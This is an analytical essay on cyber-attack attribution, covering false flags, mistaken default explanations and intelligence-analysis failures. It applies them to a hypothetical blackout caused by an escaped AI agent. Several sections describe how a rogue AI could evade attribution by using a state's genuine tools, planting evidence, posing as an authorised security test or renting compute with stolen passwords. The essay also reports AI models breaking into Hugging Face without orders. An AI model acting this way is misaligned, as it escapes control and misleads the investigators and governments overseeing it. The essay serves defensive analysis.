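Turla later used Iranian hackers' equipment on a much larger scale, almost certainly without the Iranians' knowledge. The NSA (2019), the American signals intelligence agency, described the operation in an advisory written with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Turla acquired two Iranian spying programs, Neuron and Nautilus, along with the data needed to operate them. It tested them on victims it had already hacked and then installed them on new ones. It also scanned more than 3,500 internet addresses for back doors the Iranians had left, and broke into the Iranians' own servers. From the Iranians' control panels, Turla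 could send its own malware to computers they had already infected.

The advisory does not claim that Turla was trying to frame Iran. Access to another group's victims was a sufficient motive, so the operation may not have been a false flag. It could still lead people to blame Iran, and Computer Weekly reported that the attacks appeared to come from there.

The British agency had described Turla's use of both programs in notices from late 2017 and early 2018. Nearly two years after the first notice, the agencies announced that the programs were very likely Iranian. Evidence from further victims had shown them who connected to each copy. In some cases, someone had installed the program from an address associated with Iranian hackers, and Turla had later taken it over from its own servers. Investigators could see this only because they already knew some of Turla's servers.

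### Cases that surfaced from 2024 to 2026

In January 2022, a month before Russia's full-scale invasion, hackers attacked Ukrainian government systems with a wiper called WhisperGate and posed as Poles in messages on the websites they defaced. *The Attribution Story of WhisperGate* (Adamov and Carlsson, 2025) reports that security companies linked the attack to the GRU but disagreed about which unit was responsible. Several attributed it to Unit 74455, which was behind Olympic Destroyer. An American indictment unsealed in September 2024 instead charged members of Unit 29155, better known for assassinations and sabotage.

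Adamov and Carlsson then gave technical traces of the attack to eight machine-learning classifiers, and five attributed it to the wrong unit. The training data covered only ten groups, all of which the two researchers list as Russian and state-sponsored, so the classifiers could not have attributed the attack to Poles or to an unknown group. A system built like this would also attribute a rogue AI's intrusion to a state.

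Unit 29155 ran false flag operations for years. Journalists at The Insider investigated it using leaked emails and logs from a server the hackers had left unprotected. Euromaidan Press' *Putin's hackers had priorities* (2025) recounts how the unit stole 1.5 gigabytes of customer data from Qatar's largest bank in 2016 and blamed Turkish nationalists. Its hackers also posed as Right Sector, a Ukrainian nationalist group, and published Polish officials' personal data along with insults. Militarnyi's *GRU Hacker Unit Exposed After Journalists Access Unsecured Server* relates that some officials reportedly believed the posts were genuine.

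Leaks have also exposed false flags outside computer networks. *Leaked Russian Docs Reveal 'Cognitive Strikes' on the West* (Laine, Vunš and Lozovsky, 2026) describes the Russian presidential administration's role in false-flag vandalism. In September 2025, vandals left severed pig heads outside nine mosques and cultural centres in and around Paris.

### What makes a false flag last

| Operation | False trail | What exposed it | Time until public exposure |
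|---|---|---|---|
| Turla's planted malware, November 2012 | Chinese hackers | Kaspersky's research | Over 3 years |
| TV5Monde, April 2015 | Islamic State supporters | Shared infrastructure and a malware sample | 2 months |
| Qatari bank, 2016 | Turkish nationalists | The hackers' unprotected server | 9 years |
| Turla's use of Iranian tools | Iranian hackers | Connections to the infected machines | Nearly 2 years after the first British notice |
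| Olympic Destroyer, February 2018 | North Korean and Chinese hackers | A header that did not fit its file | 27 days |

Samples of Olympic Destroyer reached a public malware database on the day of the attack, and at least half a dozen companies examined them. Their disagreement about who was responsible was a clue that evidence had been planted. Five days after the attack, Recorded Future's *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* (2018) warned that the malware's mixture of code might be a false flag. The forgers had probably planted too much evidence. In 2012, by contrast, Turla had to fool only one team, and it left that team consistent evidence pointing to a single culprit.

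But more investigators help only if they can see different evidence. Six companies examining the same wiper would all have found the same forged North Korean header. Kaspersky also had access to a server at an affected hotel and found the copy without the forgery. During the blockade, the victim's government might classify the electricity company's files, and then very few people could check each other's work.

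What a leader could learn also depended on when they asked. Nine days after the Olympic attack, they could have heard about Chinese code, North Korean code and a possible deception. Kaspersky had already found its perfect match with Lazarus, but would not publicly refute it for another 18 days.

The planted culprit also has to be believable. At TV5Monde, Islamic State had an obvious motive, and French officials initially accepted the claim. North Korea was a plausible suspect in 2018, but its visible participation in the Games gave researchers a reason to look again. If the two Koreas had been close to war, researchers would not have had that reason, though the weak password and the mismatched header would still have been there to find. Five cases can't establish a rule, but it is worrying that in the best-documented one, investigators avoided blaming the wrong country partly because relations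 between the supposed attacker and the victim had improved.

### The false flags nobody has found

Every false flag in the table was eventually exposed. One that worked would be recorded as an attack by whoever it framed, so nobody can calculate a success rate from the known cases. The exposure times also make investigators look faster than they are, because a deception that began in 2024 and will last ten years cannot be in the table yet. The Qatari bank case might still be misleading people if the hackers had protected their server.

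This doesn't show that many false flags succeed. Framing a state for years is difficult because one careless connection can expose the real operator. Intelligence agencies may also have seen through some deceptions and kept quiet to protect their sources, and those deceptions would look successful to outsiders.

Researchers can also see false flags that aren't there. When a group calling itself the Yemen Cyber Army hacked the Saudi foreign ministry in 2015, many researchers suspected Iran. Bartholomew and Guerrero-Saade suggested Sofacy instead, partly because the group used an email provider and a hosting neighbourhood that Sofacy favoured, but they admit they have no solid proof. Because any clue might be planted, a guilty state can always claim it was framed. Cisco Talos warns that each mistaken attribution gives such a state something to cite in its defence.

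### If the intruder were an AI

An AI that picked up a state's tools by accident would resemble Turla using the Iranian programs. The tools would be genuine, so there might be no internal contradiction like the one that exposed the planted evidence in Olympic Destroyer. Investigators could separate Turla's activity from Iran's because they had followed both groups for years, but they would have no such history for a newly escaped agent.

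Like a human forger, an AI that planted evidence could not know how closely anyone would look, and it might well make mistakes that investigators could find. But finding the forgery would not necessarily lead them to the AI. In the cases where investigators have identified the forger, it has been a state's hackers, so they would reasonably start by looking for another government with a motive to frame the one that was blamed. In the blockade dispute, proof that the evidence was forged could clear the rival and move suspicion to one of its allies or enemies.

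## Default explanations that would absorb unexplained AI activity

Investigators can blame the wrong party even when nobody has planted evidence. When something breaks and they don't know why, they usually assume a cause they have seen before and look for signs of it. Such a default explanation is normally sensible because most events have ordinary causes. But few investigators have encountered a rogue AI, so they would probably attribute its activity to a more familiar cause.

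### The usual suspects

Investigators faced with unexplained activity have five familiar causes to choose from: a foreign state, criminals, an insider, a software fault and authorised testing. A foreign state comes to mind when the target matters in a war. Criminals are a natural guess if the intruder collects passwords and uses them to rent computers, as gangs do to mine cryptocurrency. An AI agent working through an employee's account could pass for the employee.

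Faults can do as much damage as attacks. In June 1991, a single mistyped character in switching software disrupted 6.7 million telephone lines in Washington, D.C., for several hours, and Air & Space Forces Magazine notes that an attack on the telephone system might look much the same. John Hamre, the US deputy defence secretary from 1997 to 1999, thought telling an attack from a breakdown was the hardest problem of all. In a 2003 Frontline interview, he recalled Eligible Receiver, a 1997 exercise in which American government hackers attacked the Pentagon's own networks. For the first three days, none of the defenders believed they were under attack.

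Investigators can also mistake a test for an attack. In August 2018 the Democratic National Committee alerted the FBI to a fake login page for its voter database, which turned out to be a security test arranged by the party's Michigan branch. The opposite mistake could hide a rogue AI's attack. Developers test agents by having them break into practice systems, so an escaped agent might leave notes describing a security test, and the network's owner might assume another department had commissioned it.

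### Labels and forms

Security companies name hacking groups by their suspected country or motive. In the scheme Microsoft introduced in 2023, groups tied to China are called Typhoon, Russian ones Blizzard, Iranian ones Sandstorm and profit-seeking criminals Tempest. CrowdStrike uses Panda, Bear and Kitten for the same three countries and Spider for criminals. Microsoft gives a cluster of unknown origin the provisional label "Storm" and a number, which would be the right label for a rogue AI's activity at first. But when analysts later replace it with a permanent name, they choose mostly between countries and human motives.

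Incident records have a similar gap. Analysts who use VERIS, the vocabulary behind Verizon's annual report on data breaches, record the responsible party as external, internal, a partner or unknown, and choose a motive such as money, espionage or a grudge. An escaped agent could be recorded as external if it came from a stranger's network, a partner if a supplier was running it, or internal if it was the victim's own. Each entry could be accurate and still omit the most important fact, that nobody ordered the intrusion. An analyst can add this in a note, but people who later count incidents by category will miss it.

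Criminal and state explanations also overlap. Tenable's *Cyber Retaliation* reports that hackers affiliated with Iran's intelligence ministry increasingly work through criminal infrastructure to make attribution harder. So if a rogue AI used a gang's server, investigators could suspect a gang or a state posing as one.

### How much evidence it takes

Suppose an analyst in the blockade case starts with a 70% chance that the rival state broke into the electricity company, 25% that criminals did, 4% that the cause was a fault or an insider, and 1% that it was a rogue AI. All percentages in this example are illustrative. The analyst then finds a clue that is ten times more likely if a rogue AI is responsible than under any other explanation.

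To update, the analyst multiplies the 1 part for a rogue AI by 10 and leaves the other 99 unchanged. The rogue AI explanation now has 10 parts out of 109, or about 9%. A second independent clue of the same strength raises it to 100 parts out of 199, or about 50%.

Now suppose the crisis raises the starting probability that the rival is responsible to 90%, and the probabilities of the other explanations shrink in proportion. The probability of a rogue AI then starts at 1 in 300, and the same two clues raise it to only 25%.

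| Strong clues found | No crisis: rival state | No crisis: rogue AI | Crisis: rival state | Crisis: rogue AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 1% | 90% | 0.3% |
| One | 64% | 9% | 87% | 3% |
| Two | 35% | 50% | 68% | 25% |
| Three | 6% | 91% | 21% | 77% |

After two clues, the analyst outside the crisis thinks a rogue AI is the most likely culprit, while the analyst in the crisis still thinks the rival is by far the most likely. Both have reasoned correctly. The crisis has made an attack by the rival more likely without making rogue AIs any rarer, so a rogue AI accounts for a smaller share of the probability.

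Raising the first figure can be right. After the events of 28 February 2026 in Iran, *Crisis in Iran*, by the security company Cyderes, warned of possible Iranian retaliation, although nobody had yet confirmed any new Iranian activity. Tenable later described Iranian-linked hackers running destructive campaigns against critical infrastructure.

A crisis can also make activity that once seemed harmless look suspicious. Laura Wigod, who ran the website of the city of Mountain View, California, was thrilled when visitors from Middle Eastern countries first appeared on the site in the summer of 2001. Kirk's television documentary *Cyber War!* recounts how, after the September 11 attacks, a local detective began investigating such visits as possible reconnaissance of dams, power systems and emergency telephones. The suspicion may have been justified, since the FBI later found a broader pattern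 of intrusions.

The example overstates how well an analyst would do. It assumes that people revise their judgments as far as the evidence warrants, but they often resist doing so. It also assumes that the clues are independent, but inhuman speed and activity at all hours are linked because both follow from a program being in charge.

Clues that an AI agent carried out an intrusion may not clear the rival, and can even strengthen a mistaken case against it. Suppose the rival already uses agents for hacking, criminals don't, and the clue is ten times more likely when an agent is at work. If the analyst again starts with a 70% probability that the rival did it, the rival's share must now be multiplied by ten along with the rogue AI's. The probability of a rogue AI rises to only about 1.4%, while the rival's rises to about 95%.

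An analyst who never considers rogue AI as an explanation in effect gives it a probability of zero, which no amount of evidence can raise.

### Solar Sunrise

The closest historical match to the blockade case is a series of computer break-ins in February 1998 known as Solar Sunrise. Iraq had been obstructing United Nations weapons inspectors, and the United States was sending about 2,000 Marines and a third aircraft carrier to the Persian Gulf. On the first Monday of the month, analysts at the US Air Force's monitoring centre in San Antonio, Texas, noticed a pattern among the hundreds of suspicious connections they saw every day. The Irish Times' *Cyber attack reveals need for more security* reports that the intruders seemed to come from Harvard University, and later from institutions in Utah and Texas.

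The intruders were exploiting a known flaw in Solaris, an operating system widely used at defence installations. Many administrators had ignored a warning the previous December to fix it. By 25 February the FBI knew of at least 11 compromised Defense Department systems, according to the National Security Archive (2023), a research institute that has published many of the case files.

Several clues pointed to Iraq. The break-ins coincided with the military build-up. The hacked networks were unclassified, but they held logistics and administrative records, which the CIA's director, George Tenet, later called central to managing and deploying American forces. Some of the traffic came through Emirnet, an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates that was one of the few gateways into Iraq.

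Hamre told President Clinton early on that the intrusions might be the first shots of a real cyber war, perhaps fired by Iraq. The head of Interpol's American office later testified that many military officials had suspected Iraq because of the timing and the Middle Eastern provider (testimony reposted on the Information Security News mailing list). More than two weeks into the case, the FBI's *Solar Sunrise Computer Intrusion* (1998), a memo to its field offices, still described the scale and timing of the intrusions as a major concern.

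Officials had a second familiar explanation, because hackers probed the Pentagon's computers every day. *Hamre Acts to Hamper Hackers* (Kozaryn, 1998) quotes Hamre as saying that after about a week officials were convinced it was "probably hackers", but couldn't be sure because part of the trail ran overseas.

Investigators took longer to be certain who was responsible. They sought nine court orders to follow the connections, which also ran through Germany, France, Israel and Taiwan. While tracing the intruders, they kept them out of new systems and fed them worthless files without alerting them. On 25 February, agents searched the homes of two California teenagers, who confessed in front of their parents. Asked why he had done it, one of the boys replied, "It's the power, dude." *Items proposed for dissemination to the NSC*, a memo from the FBI's director (Freeh, 1998), records that both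 also gave information about a third suspect in Israel. The suspect was Ehud Tenebaum, a slightly older teenager who had been guiding them.

In the Department of Defense's *DoD News Briefing* (1998), held the same day, Hamre told reporters he saw no evidence of a tie to Iraq. That was 22 days after the Air Force alerted the FBI. The United States had neither publicly accused Iraq nor retaliated against it for the break-ins. But it was lucky that the intruders did no lasting damage that the Pentagon knew of, and that on 23 February the UN secretary-general, Kofi Annan, reached a deal with Baghdad that averted American air strikes. If the logistics systems had failed as the strikes were about to begin, Clinton might have had to act on an assessment of "probably hackers".

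A rogue AI could have produced every clue that pointed to Iraq. Freeh's memo dates the rise in this kind of intrusion to mid-January, before the February deployment, so the timing was largely a coincidence. The teenagers broke into unpatched military computers, and the Emirates were one stop on a long route. An AI looking for easy targets would do much the same. But investigators who traced its intrusions would reach a rented server and find no one who could confess.

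Four years earlier, in 1994, the United States came close to being wrongly suspected itself. A teenager in Britain compromised 30 systems at Rome Laboratory, an Air Force research centre in New York State, and used them to reach a nuclear research institute in South Korea. American officials didn't know at first whether the institute was in the North or the South. Washington was then in a confrontation with North Korea over its nuclear programme, and they feared that Pyongyang would conclude that the Air Force had attacked it. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *At War With Sweepers, Sniffers, Trapdoors, and Worms* describes officials contemplating an international incident and perhaps open conflict.

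### A water pump, a laptop and a bank

On 10 November 2011 an intelligence centre in Illinois reported that someone using a Russian internet address had hacked a local water utility, switched its control system on and off, and burned out a pump. *Illinois Water Pump Failure Report* (2011), from ICS-CERT, the federal team that handles such incidents, states that federal analysts learned of the claim on 16 November and could not confirm it from the log they received. By then the Illinois report had leaked, and journalists were calling the incident the first successful cyberattack on an American public utility. Krebs on Security's *DHS Blasts Reports of Illinois Water Station Hack* (2011) describes how federal officials rebutted the claim on 22 November.

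Jim Mimlitz, an American contractor, had logged in from Russia while on holiday there, five months before the pump failed. Investigators assumed that someone had stolen his password. He told the Associated Press (2011) that he could have cleared the matter up quickly if they had phoned him. The pump had worn out. A senior official said in The Christian Science Monitor's *Illinois utility targeted by cybersaboteurs US pours water on the idea* that federal investigators could rule out an intrusion because this utility kept unusually good logs.

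On 29 December 2016, the Obama administration expelled 35 Russian diplomats over interference in the presidential election and published a list of technical traces of Russian hacking for companies to look for. Burlington Electric, a Vermont utility, found a match on one laptop, and on 30 December the Washington Post reported that Russian hackers had penetrated the American power grid. The laptop wasn't connected to the grid's control systems. It had contacted a listed internet address when an employee checked a Yahoo email account, and by 2 January the Post was reporting that Russia did not appear to have targeted the utility. Because the list contained only traces associated with Russia, any match was bound to suggest Russia.

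After hackers stole contact details for 76 million households from JPMorgan Chase in the summer of 2014, American officials wondered whether Russia was retaliating for recent US sanctions over Ukraine. In October the FBI said it had no sign of that. In November 2015, prosecutors charged three men behind a stock fraud, who wanted the details so they could promote shares to the bank's customers. Their hacker, Andrei Tyurin, was a Russian living in Moscow, but he was working for them rather than for the Russian government.

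| Case | First suspicion | Tension at the time | Real cause | Time to correction | Retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar Sunrise, 1998 | Iraq | US preparing air strikes on Iraq | Teenagers in California and Israel | About 3 weeks | None |
| Illinois water pump, 2011 | Russian hackers | No particular crisis | Worn-out pump | 12 days | None |
| JPMorgan, 2014 | Russian revenge for sanctions | Conflict in Ukraine | Stock fraudsters | About 2 months; charges after 14 | None |
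| Vermont laptop, 2016 | Russian government hackers | Diplomats expelled the day before | An employee checking email | 3 days | None |

Nobody retaliated in any of these cases, which is encouraging, but the physical damage was limited to one pump, and no government had to respond to a blackout. Tension did not always slow the correction. The Vermont mistake came in the middle of a diplomatic rupture and lasted three days. Easy access to evidence seems to have mattered more. Investigators in Vermont had the laptop itself, and those in Illinois had good logs and a contractor ready to explain what had happened. In the other two cases, investigators had to trace people across borders.

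### When AI was the first suspect

Suspicion fell on AI in November 2026, when failures hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, United Airlines and the NSA, among others, between 11 and 17 November. A network malfunction at the Federal Aviation Administration stopped departures across the United States for more than four hours, the longest such stop in 25 years. Nield (2026), in *'Plan for more disruption, not less'*, called that week the worst for technology outages in 13 years.

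The aviation agency had begun rolling out an AI tool for routing air traffic only days before flights stopped. Tangermann (2026), in *Homeland Security Head Says Huge Outages Are Linked to AI*, reports that the timing fed speculation that the tool was to blame. The transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, denied that AI was responsible and blamed a contractor. Then the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, told Fox News that an unnamed contact in the technology industry believed "the SI" was causing the outages, and that this made sense to him. SI, short for super intelligence, is the administration's term for AI.

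Other officials rejected both sabotage and any common cause. *Rubio says 'zero' information that US outages are linked* (Price and Cooper, 2026) reports that Secretary of State Marco Rubio saw no evidence of hackers, criminals, another state or any other "malign actor". He had a diplomatic reason to be reassuring, since he was travelling with President Trump to meet the Chinese and Russian presidents, but the technical findings supported his account. Engineers traced almost all the failures to routine maintenance or bugs (Kitson, 2026, *Old infrastructure, AI-driven fixes behind wave of US outages*).

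AI did play an indirect part. Companies and agencies were hurrying to fix security flaws that AI tools had found, and hurried fixes can break things. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, attributed the NSA's outage to one such round of fixes. Microsoft blamed a hidden defect in its own network fix and specifically ruled out AI and agents.

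In Rasmussen Reports' *Tech Troubles*, a poll published on 24 November, 46% still thought the outages were no coincidence. Some of the alarm online may have been artificial. *Bots amplified conspiracy theories and panic about recent tech outages* (Sabin, 2026) reports research that attributed nearly a third of the conspiratorial posts to suspected bots of unknown origin.

AI has become a familiar explanation, but mostly as a source of bad software. Mullin's contact described programs that rewrite code and cause further failures as they repair themselves. Allen (2026), in *Yes, all these tech outages are absolutely related*, blamed executives for replacing experienced developers with AI-written code. Neither described an agent that breaks into other people's networks without orders. An official who hears that "AI did it" may therefore think of a software fault and call in programmers when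 the situation needs people who can hunt an intruder.

The false alarm could also make officials readier to dismiss the next suspicion, which would usually be wise. Whittaker (2026), a journalist who has covered security for more than a decade, writes in *Outages keep piling up* that people's first question about a big outage is whether it was a cyberattack, and that the answer is almost always no. But intrusions do happen. On 24 November, news emerged that someone had breached an unclassified CIA system, and it was not clear who. Rubio's earlier list of suspects would be a natural place to start looking, and it does not include an AI acting on its own.

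Rogue AI deserves more weight than it once did, because OpenAI's models have already broken into Hugging Face without orders. If the analyst in the blockade case gave it a starting probability of 5% instead of 1%, one strong clue would raise that to about 34% and two would raise it to about 84%. The November outages are a poor reason to choose the higher figure, because a faulty router or a failed update is no more likely if rogue AIs exist than if they don't.

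## Why analysts hold on to the wrong explanation

Official inquiries into famous intelligence failures have examined why analysts are slow to give up a wrong explanation. Sometimes analysts hold a theory so firmly that they disregard contrary reports (fixed preconception). They may also assume that another actor thinks and wants what they would in its place (mirror imaging), or never seriously consider the true explanation (failure of imagination).

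### Israel's "conception"

On 6 October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israel, whose military intelligence had judged war unlikely. The government's inquiry, the Agranat Commission (1974), put much of the blame on "obdurate adherence" to a theory known as "the conception". According to this theory, Egypt would not go to war until it had enough air power to strike deep inside Israel and paralyse its main airfields, and Syria would launch an all-out attack only together with Egypt. Egypt lacked the aircraft, so analysts concluded that the troops massing at the Suez Canal were on exercise.

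The theory had once been reasonable, but the commission found that it had become obsolete. Egypt was planning a limited war, and its anti-aircraft missiles could protect a canal crossing. Some officers noticed the danger. The Jewish Virtual Library's *The Agranat Commission* describes a lieutenant in Southern Command who gave his superior documents about Egyptian war preparations on 1 and 3 October. Keinon's *Protocols show officer reprimanded for '73 warning* reports that another intelligence officer was reprimanded for predicting a Syrian attack.

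The analysts had also been right in May 1973, when they called Egypt's massing of troops an exercise although some senior officers disagreed. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Declassified Yom Kippur War papers reveal new insights into '73 intel units*, this success made them more confident in October, and most still expected no war the day before it began.

The second cause the commission named was that the director of military intelligence had assured the army he could warn it of an all-out attack in good time, so the army felt safe to wait. But Egypt kept its plan secret even within its own forces. The Jerusalem Post's *Over 93% of Egyptian officers did not know about Yom Kippur War* reports that at least 93% of Egyptian officers did not know two days beforehand that they were about to attack. An Israeli spy among them would probably have reported, honestly, that he had heard of no plan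 for war.

A government could hold a similar conception about AI, namely that agents break into power companies only when a state or a gang sends them. This was a fair working assumption until OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The government might also expect any developer whose model escapes to notice and say so. In the blockade case, the software company has noticed nothing, and officials could mistake its silence for evidence that no model has escaped.

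### Iraq's missing weapons

The CIA's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), by the agency veteran Richards Heuer, gives an example of mirror imaging from 1977, when American intelligence found what looked like a nuclear test site in South Africa. Many analysts, especially those who knew least about the country, dismissed the evidence because they saw no enemy against whom Pretoria could usefully use a bomb. South Africa later built nuclear weapons. In his closing checklist, *Improving Intelligence Analysis*, Heuer therefore advises analysts to be especially careful with assumptions about another country's national interest.

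Mirror imaging also contributed to the mistake over Iraq. In October 2002 the American agencies told policymakers that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme, had biological weapons and probably held up to 500 metric tons of chemical weapons. The presidential WMD Commission's *Case Study* concluded that "these assessments were all wrong". Iraq had destroyed its stocks after the 1991 Gulf War but went on obstructing inspectors, and analysts did not see why a government with nothing to hide would do that. Saddam Hussein later told the FBI that he had lied about his weapons to keep Iran guessing and deterred, according to the National Security Archive (2013). In a 2006 review, discussed in *CIA Declassifies 'Oops' Review on Iraq WMDs* (2012), the CIA admitted that analysts had failed to see the issue "through an Iraqi prism".

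The WMD Commission doubted that more attention to Iraqi politics would have changed the conclusion that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, because the intelligence agencies' regional experts also assumed that Saddam would never give them up. It was more critical of how analysts handled evidence. They had started with a reasonable hypothesis, since Iraq had used chemical weapons and had hidden a large nuclear programme before 1991. Over time they became so sure of it that they were in effect demanding proof that Iraq did *not* have the weapons.

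When Iraq bought high-strength aluminium tubes, most agencies thought they were for centrifuges, which enrich uranium. The tubes' dimensions and material were identical to those of the tubes in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. Iraq said the new tubes were for rockets too, but analysts called this a cover story. The army's rocket specialists then advised that the tubes' specifications were too precise for rockets, without knowing the specifications of the Iraqi rocket or of comparable American ones. The commission wrote that analysts had built "a theory that almost could not be disproved", because they counted both supporting and contradictory facts in its favour.

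Part of this was bad logic. Analysts concluded that the tubes would go into centrifuges because they *could*. *Applying Epistemology to Intelligence Analysis* (2025), published in the CIA's own journal, criticizes Heuer and his followers for attributing failures to emotion and psychological bias while neglecting errors of inference like this one.

An analyst could treat the rival in the blockade case in the same way, reading its denial as a lie, the hunt for passwords with no military use as a feint, the intruder's indifference to public warnings as resolve, and the lack of an intercepted order as good secrecy. Any one of these readings could be correct, but an analyst who accepts all of them has ruled out any evidence that could clear the rival, and has started to treat missing evidence of a sponsor as proof that the sponsor is skilled.

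Each of these readings also attributes a human motive to the intruder. But an AI agent might ignore a public warning because its task doesn't involve reading the news, and might enter an electricity company's network because a stolen password happened to work there. Analysts who consider a rogue AI could still make the mistake of mirror-imaging, expecting it to want power or revenge, and then rule it out because the intruder seems to want neither.

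### Imagination and noise

The 9/11 Commission concluded in 2004 that the most important failure before the September 2001 attacks was one of imagination. Several people in and outside government had considered that an airliner could be used as a weapon, but the intelligence agencies had not worked out how terrorists might do it or what signs to look for.

Roberta Wohlstetter had explained the surprise at Pearl Harbor differently in her 1962 history of the attack. American codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic messages, and officials had plenty of signs that war was coming. But these "signals", as she called them, arrived among a great deal of "noise", reports that pointed to other places, often Southeast Asia, or to nothing at all. The army's commander in Hawaii, Walter Short, received a war warning on 27 November 1941 and prepared for local saboteurs. His men parked their aircraft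 close together to make them easier to guard, which left them more vulnerable to bombing.

The two accounts call for different remedies. If nobody has thought of an attack, the remedy is to write down the scenario and list its warning signs, but if analysts already have the signals and can't pick them out, another list may only add to the noise. The WMD Commission described another problem. After September 11, critics had wanted agencies to share information so that somebody could put the pieces together. But on Iraq, analysts already knew what their colleagues thought, and most of them agreed. More sharing would not have helped, and the commission wanted more competition between agencies.

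Until 2026, the difficulty was mostly in imagining a rogue AI incident. Now that officials have heard of such incidents, the difficulty looks more like Wohlstetter's problem, because they would still have to recognise one among thousands of ordinary intrusions. In the blockade case, the electricity company has the intruder's commands, a cloud provider has records of computers rented with stolen passwords, and the AI developer has the logs of a routine software job. Each may see only petty fraud, or nothing unusual, in its own records.

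### Rewards, layers and leaders

Organisations can make a wrong explanation harder to give up. The reprimanded Israeli officer's colleagues had reason to keep similar doubts to themselves. The WMD Commission found that American agencies rewarded analysts for the number of reports they finished, which left less time for the research that might have exposed a bad assumption. An analyst who wrongly suggests a rogue AI may also find it hard to be taken seriously again, which is less of a risk when wrongly blaming the usual rival because many colleagues will have made the same mistake.

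Agencies can also overcorrect for their last mistake. After the 1991 Gulf War, American intelligence discovered that Iraq had been much closer to a nuclear bomb than almost anyone had expected, and analysts were determined not to underestimate Saddam again. An agency that had recently missed a real attack by the rival might likewise be too quick to blame the rival for the blackout.

The WMD Commission used "layering" to mean building one judgment on another without carrying forward the uncertainty of the first. A senior chemical weapons analyst recalled that he and his colleagues had been coming to think Iraq did not have much of a chemical weapons programme. Then a source code-named Curveball made up a report that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories. The analysts reasoned that a country hiding biological weapons was probably hiding chemical ones too, and became more confident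 again that Iraq had them.

The same thing could happen with the blackout. Suppose analysts are 80% sure that the intrusion belongs to a known cluster. If it does, they are 80% sure that the cluster belongs to a unit of the rival's intelligence service. If that is also true, they are 80% sure that the unit was acting on orders. The chance that all three are true is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. A summary that gives only the last judgment would make that chance look like 80%.

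Repetition can have a similar effect. The President's Daily Brief, a set of short articles that the president receives each morning, covered Iraq's weapons so often that one source could seem like many. Kerr, Wolfe and colleagues (2005), in *Issues for the US Intelligence Community*, add that CIA reports often described the same source in different ways, so analysts thought they had more corroboration than they did. Kerr and his colleagues, all former senior intelligence officers, also found that the agencies had concentrated on gathering details about weapons programmes they already believed in, rather than trying to learn whether the programmes existed.

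Sources disagree about how much leaders contributed to the wrong assessments of Iraqi weapons. The WMD Commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed the assessments, and the analysts it interviewed all denied changing a judgment for that reason. Prados (2008), in *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings*, argues from later documents that the agencies did give in to the White House. A draft of the CIA's public paper on Iraqi weapons dates from July 2002, before anyone had requested the formal estimate. Kerr and colleagues think that policymakers mostly deferred to the agencies on weapons but ignored their largely correct assessments of what would happen after Saddam fell.

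A crisis can affect analysis even if nobody gives an improper order. Analysts told the WMD Commission that they leaned towards the worst case because American troops would soon face whatever weapons Iraq had, but the October estimate left this out. A president whose cities have lost power will want to know quickly who did it, but that question assumes that somebody ordered it.

### Setting the explanations side by side

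Heuer designed a procedure to stop analysts from settling on the first explanation that fits. His *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* sets out eight steps:

1. List every reasonable hypothesis, preferably with colleagues who hold different views.
2. List the important evidence and arguments, including anything that ought to be there but is missing.
3. Draw a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. Take one piece of evidence at a time and mark whether it is consistent with each hypothesis.
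4. Reconsider the hypotheses, and remove evidence that fits all of them equally well.
5. Rank the hypotheses by trying to disprove them. The most likely is usually the one with the least evidence against it.
6. Check whether the result depends on a few items that could be wrong or deceptive.
7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, including the losing ones.
8. Say what future events would change the conclusion.

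The matrix below applies the procedure to the blockade case. C means consistent and I means inconsistent. Some of the evidence is new and invented for the illustration.

| Evidence | Rival state | Criminals | Another state framing the rival | Rogue AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The blackout came nine days into the dispute | C | C | C | C |
| Traffic came through rented servers | C | C | C | C |
| The intruder hunted for passwords to cloud computing accounts | I | C | I | C |
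| Nobody demanded a ransom | C | I | C | C |
| No clues in the software point to the rival | C | C | I | C |
| Spies found no order from the rival's leaders | I | C | C | C |
| Commands ran day and night at machine speed | I | I | I | C |
| **Items against** | **3** | **2** | **3** | **0** |

The first two rows fit every hypothesis, so step 4 removes them. The rogue AI hypothesis then leads, with no evidence against it. Step 6 makes this result look less secure. If states and gangs also use AI agents, the last row fits every hypothesis too, and the scores become 2, 1, 2 and 0. If the spies have poor access to the rival's leaders, their failure to find an order means little, and the rival's score falls to 1. An analyst who then decides that the password hunt was a feint lowers it to 0, level with the rogue AI, and will probably choose the rival. The matrix can't prevent this, but a reviewer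 can use it to see which three decisions kept the favoured explanation from being rejected.

The rogue AI hypothesis's count of zero contradictions is also suspicious. Nobody knows much about how an escaped agent would behave, so almost any evidence is consistent with one. Counting contradictions therefore favours vague hypotheses, and it doesn't account for how rare such agents are. The analyst also discards some of the best evidence against the rival by removing the timing, because a blackout during the dispute is consistent with a rogue AI but more likely if the rival is responsible. To make the comparison fairer, the analyst would have to say in advance what a rogue AI would not do. For example, cutting power only to the bases that support the blockade would count against the rogue AI hypothesis.

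For step 8, the analyst might watch for the same intruder in the rival's own power stations, or for the stolen passwords used to rent computers for a job with no military purpose. Either would strengthen the case for a rogue AI, and an intercepted order would weaken it.

### Does the method help?

Experiments on Heuer's procedure are discouraging, although he called it proven. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, tested 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation, most of them fairly new to the job. A random half had half a day's training in the procedure and used it, while the others worked however they liked.

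The analysts had to work out which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They had the size of each tribe, 12 pieces of evidence about the man, such as his language, and figures for how common each trait was in each tribe. The right answer was the most probable tribe, which had a 46% probability under Bayes' theorem. Nine of the 25 trained analysts (36%) chose it, as did eight of the 24 untrained analysts who gave an answer (33%). Random guesses would be right 25% of the time.

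| What analysts did | Trained (of 25) | Untrained (of 25) |
|---|---|---|
| Identified all the relevant evidence | 23 | 17 |
| Considered how well each item separated the hypotheses | 20 | 8 |
| Checked how far the conclusion depended on assumptions | 15 | 1 |
| Used the sizes of the tribes | 3 | 13 |

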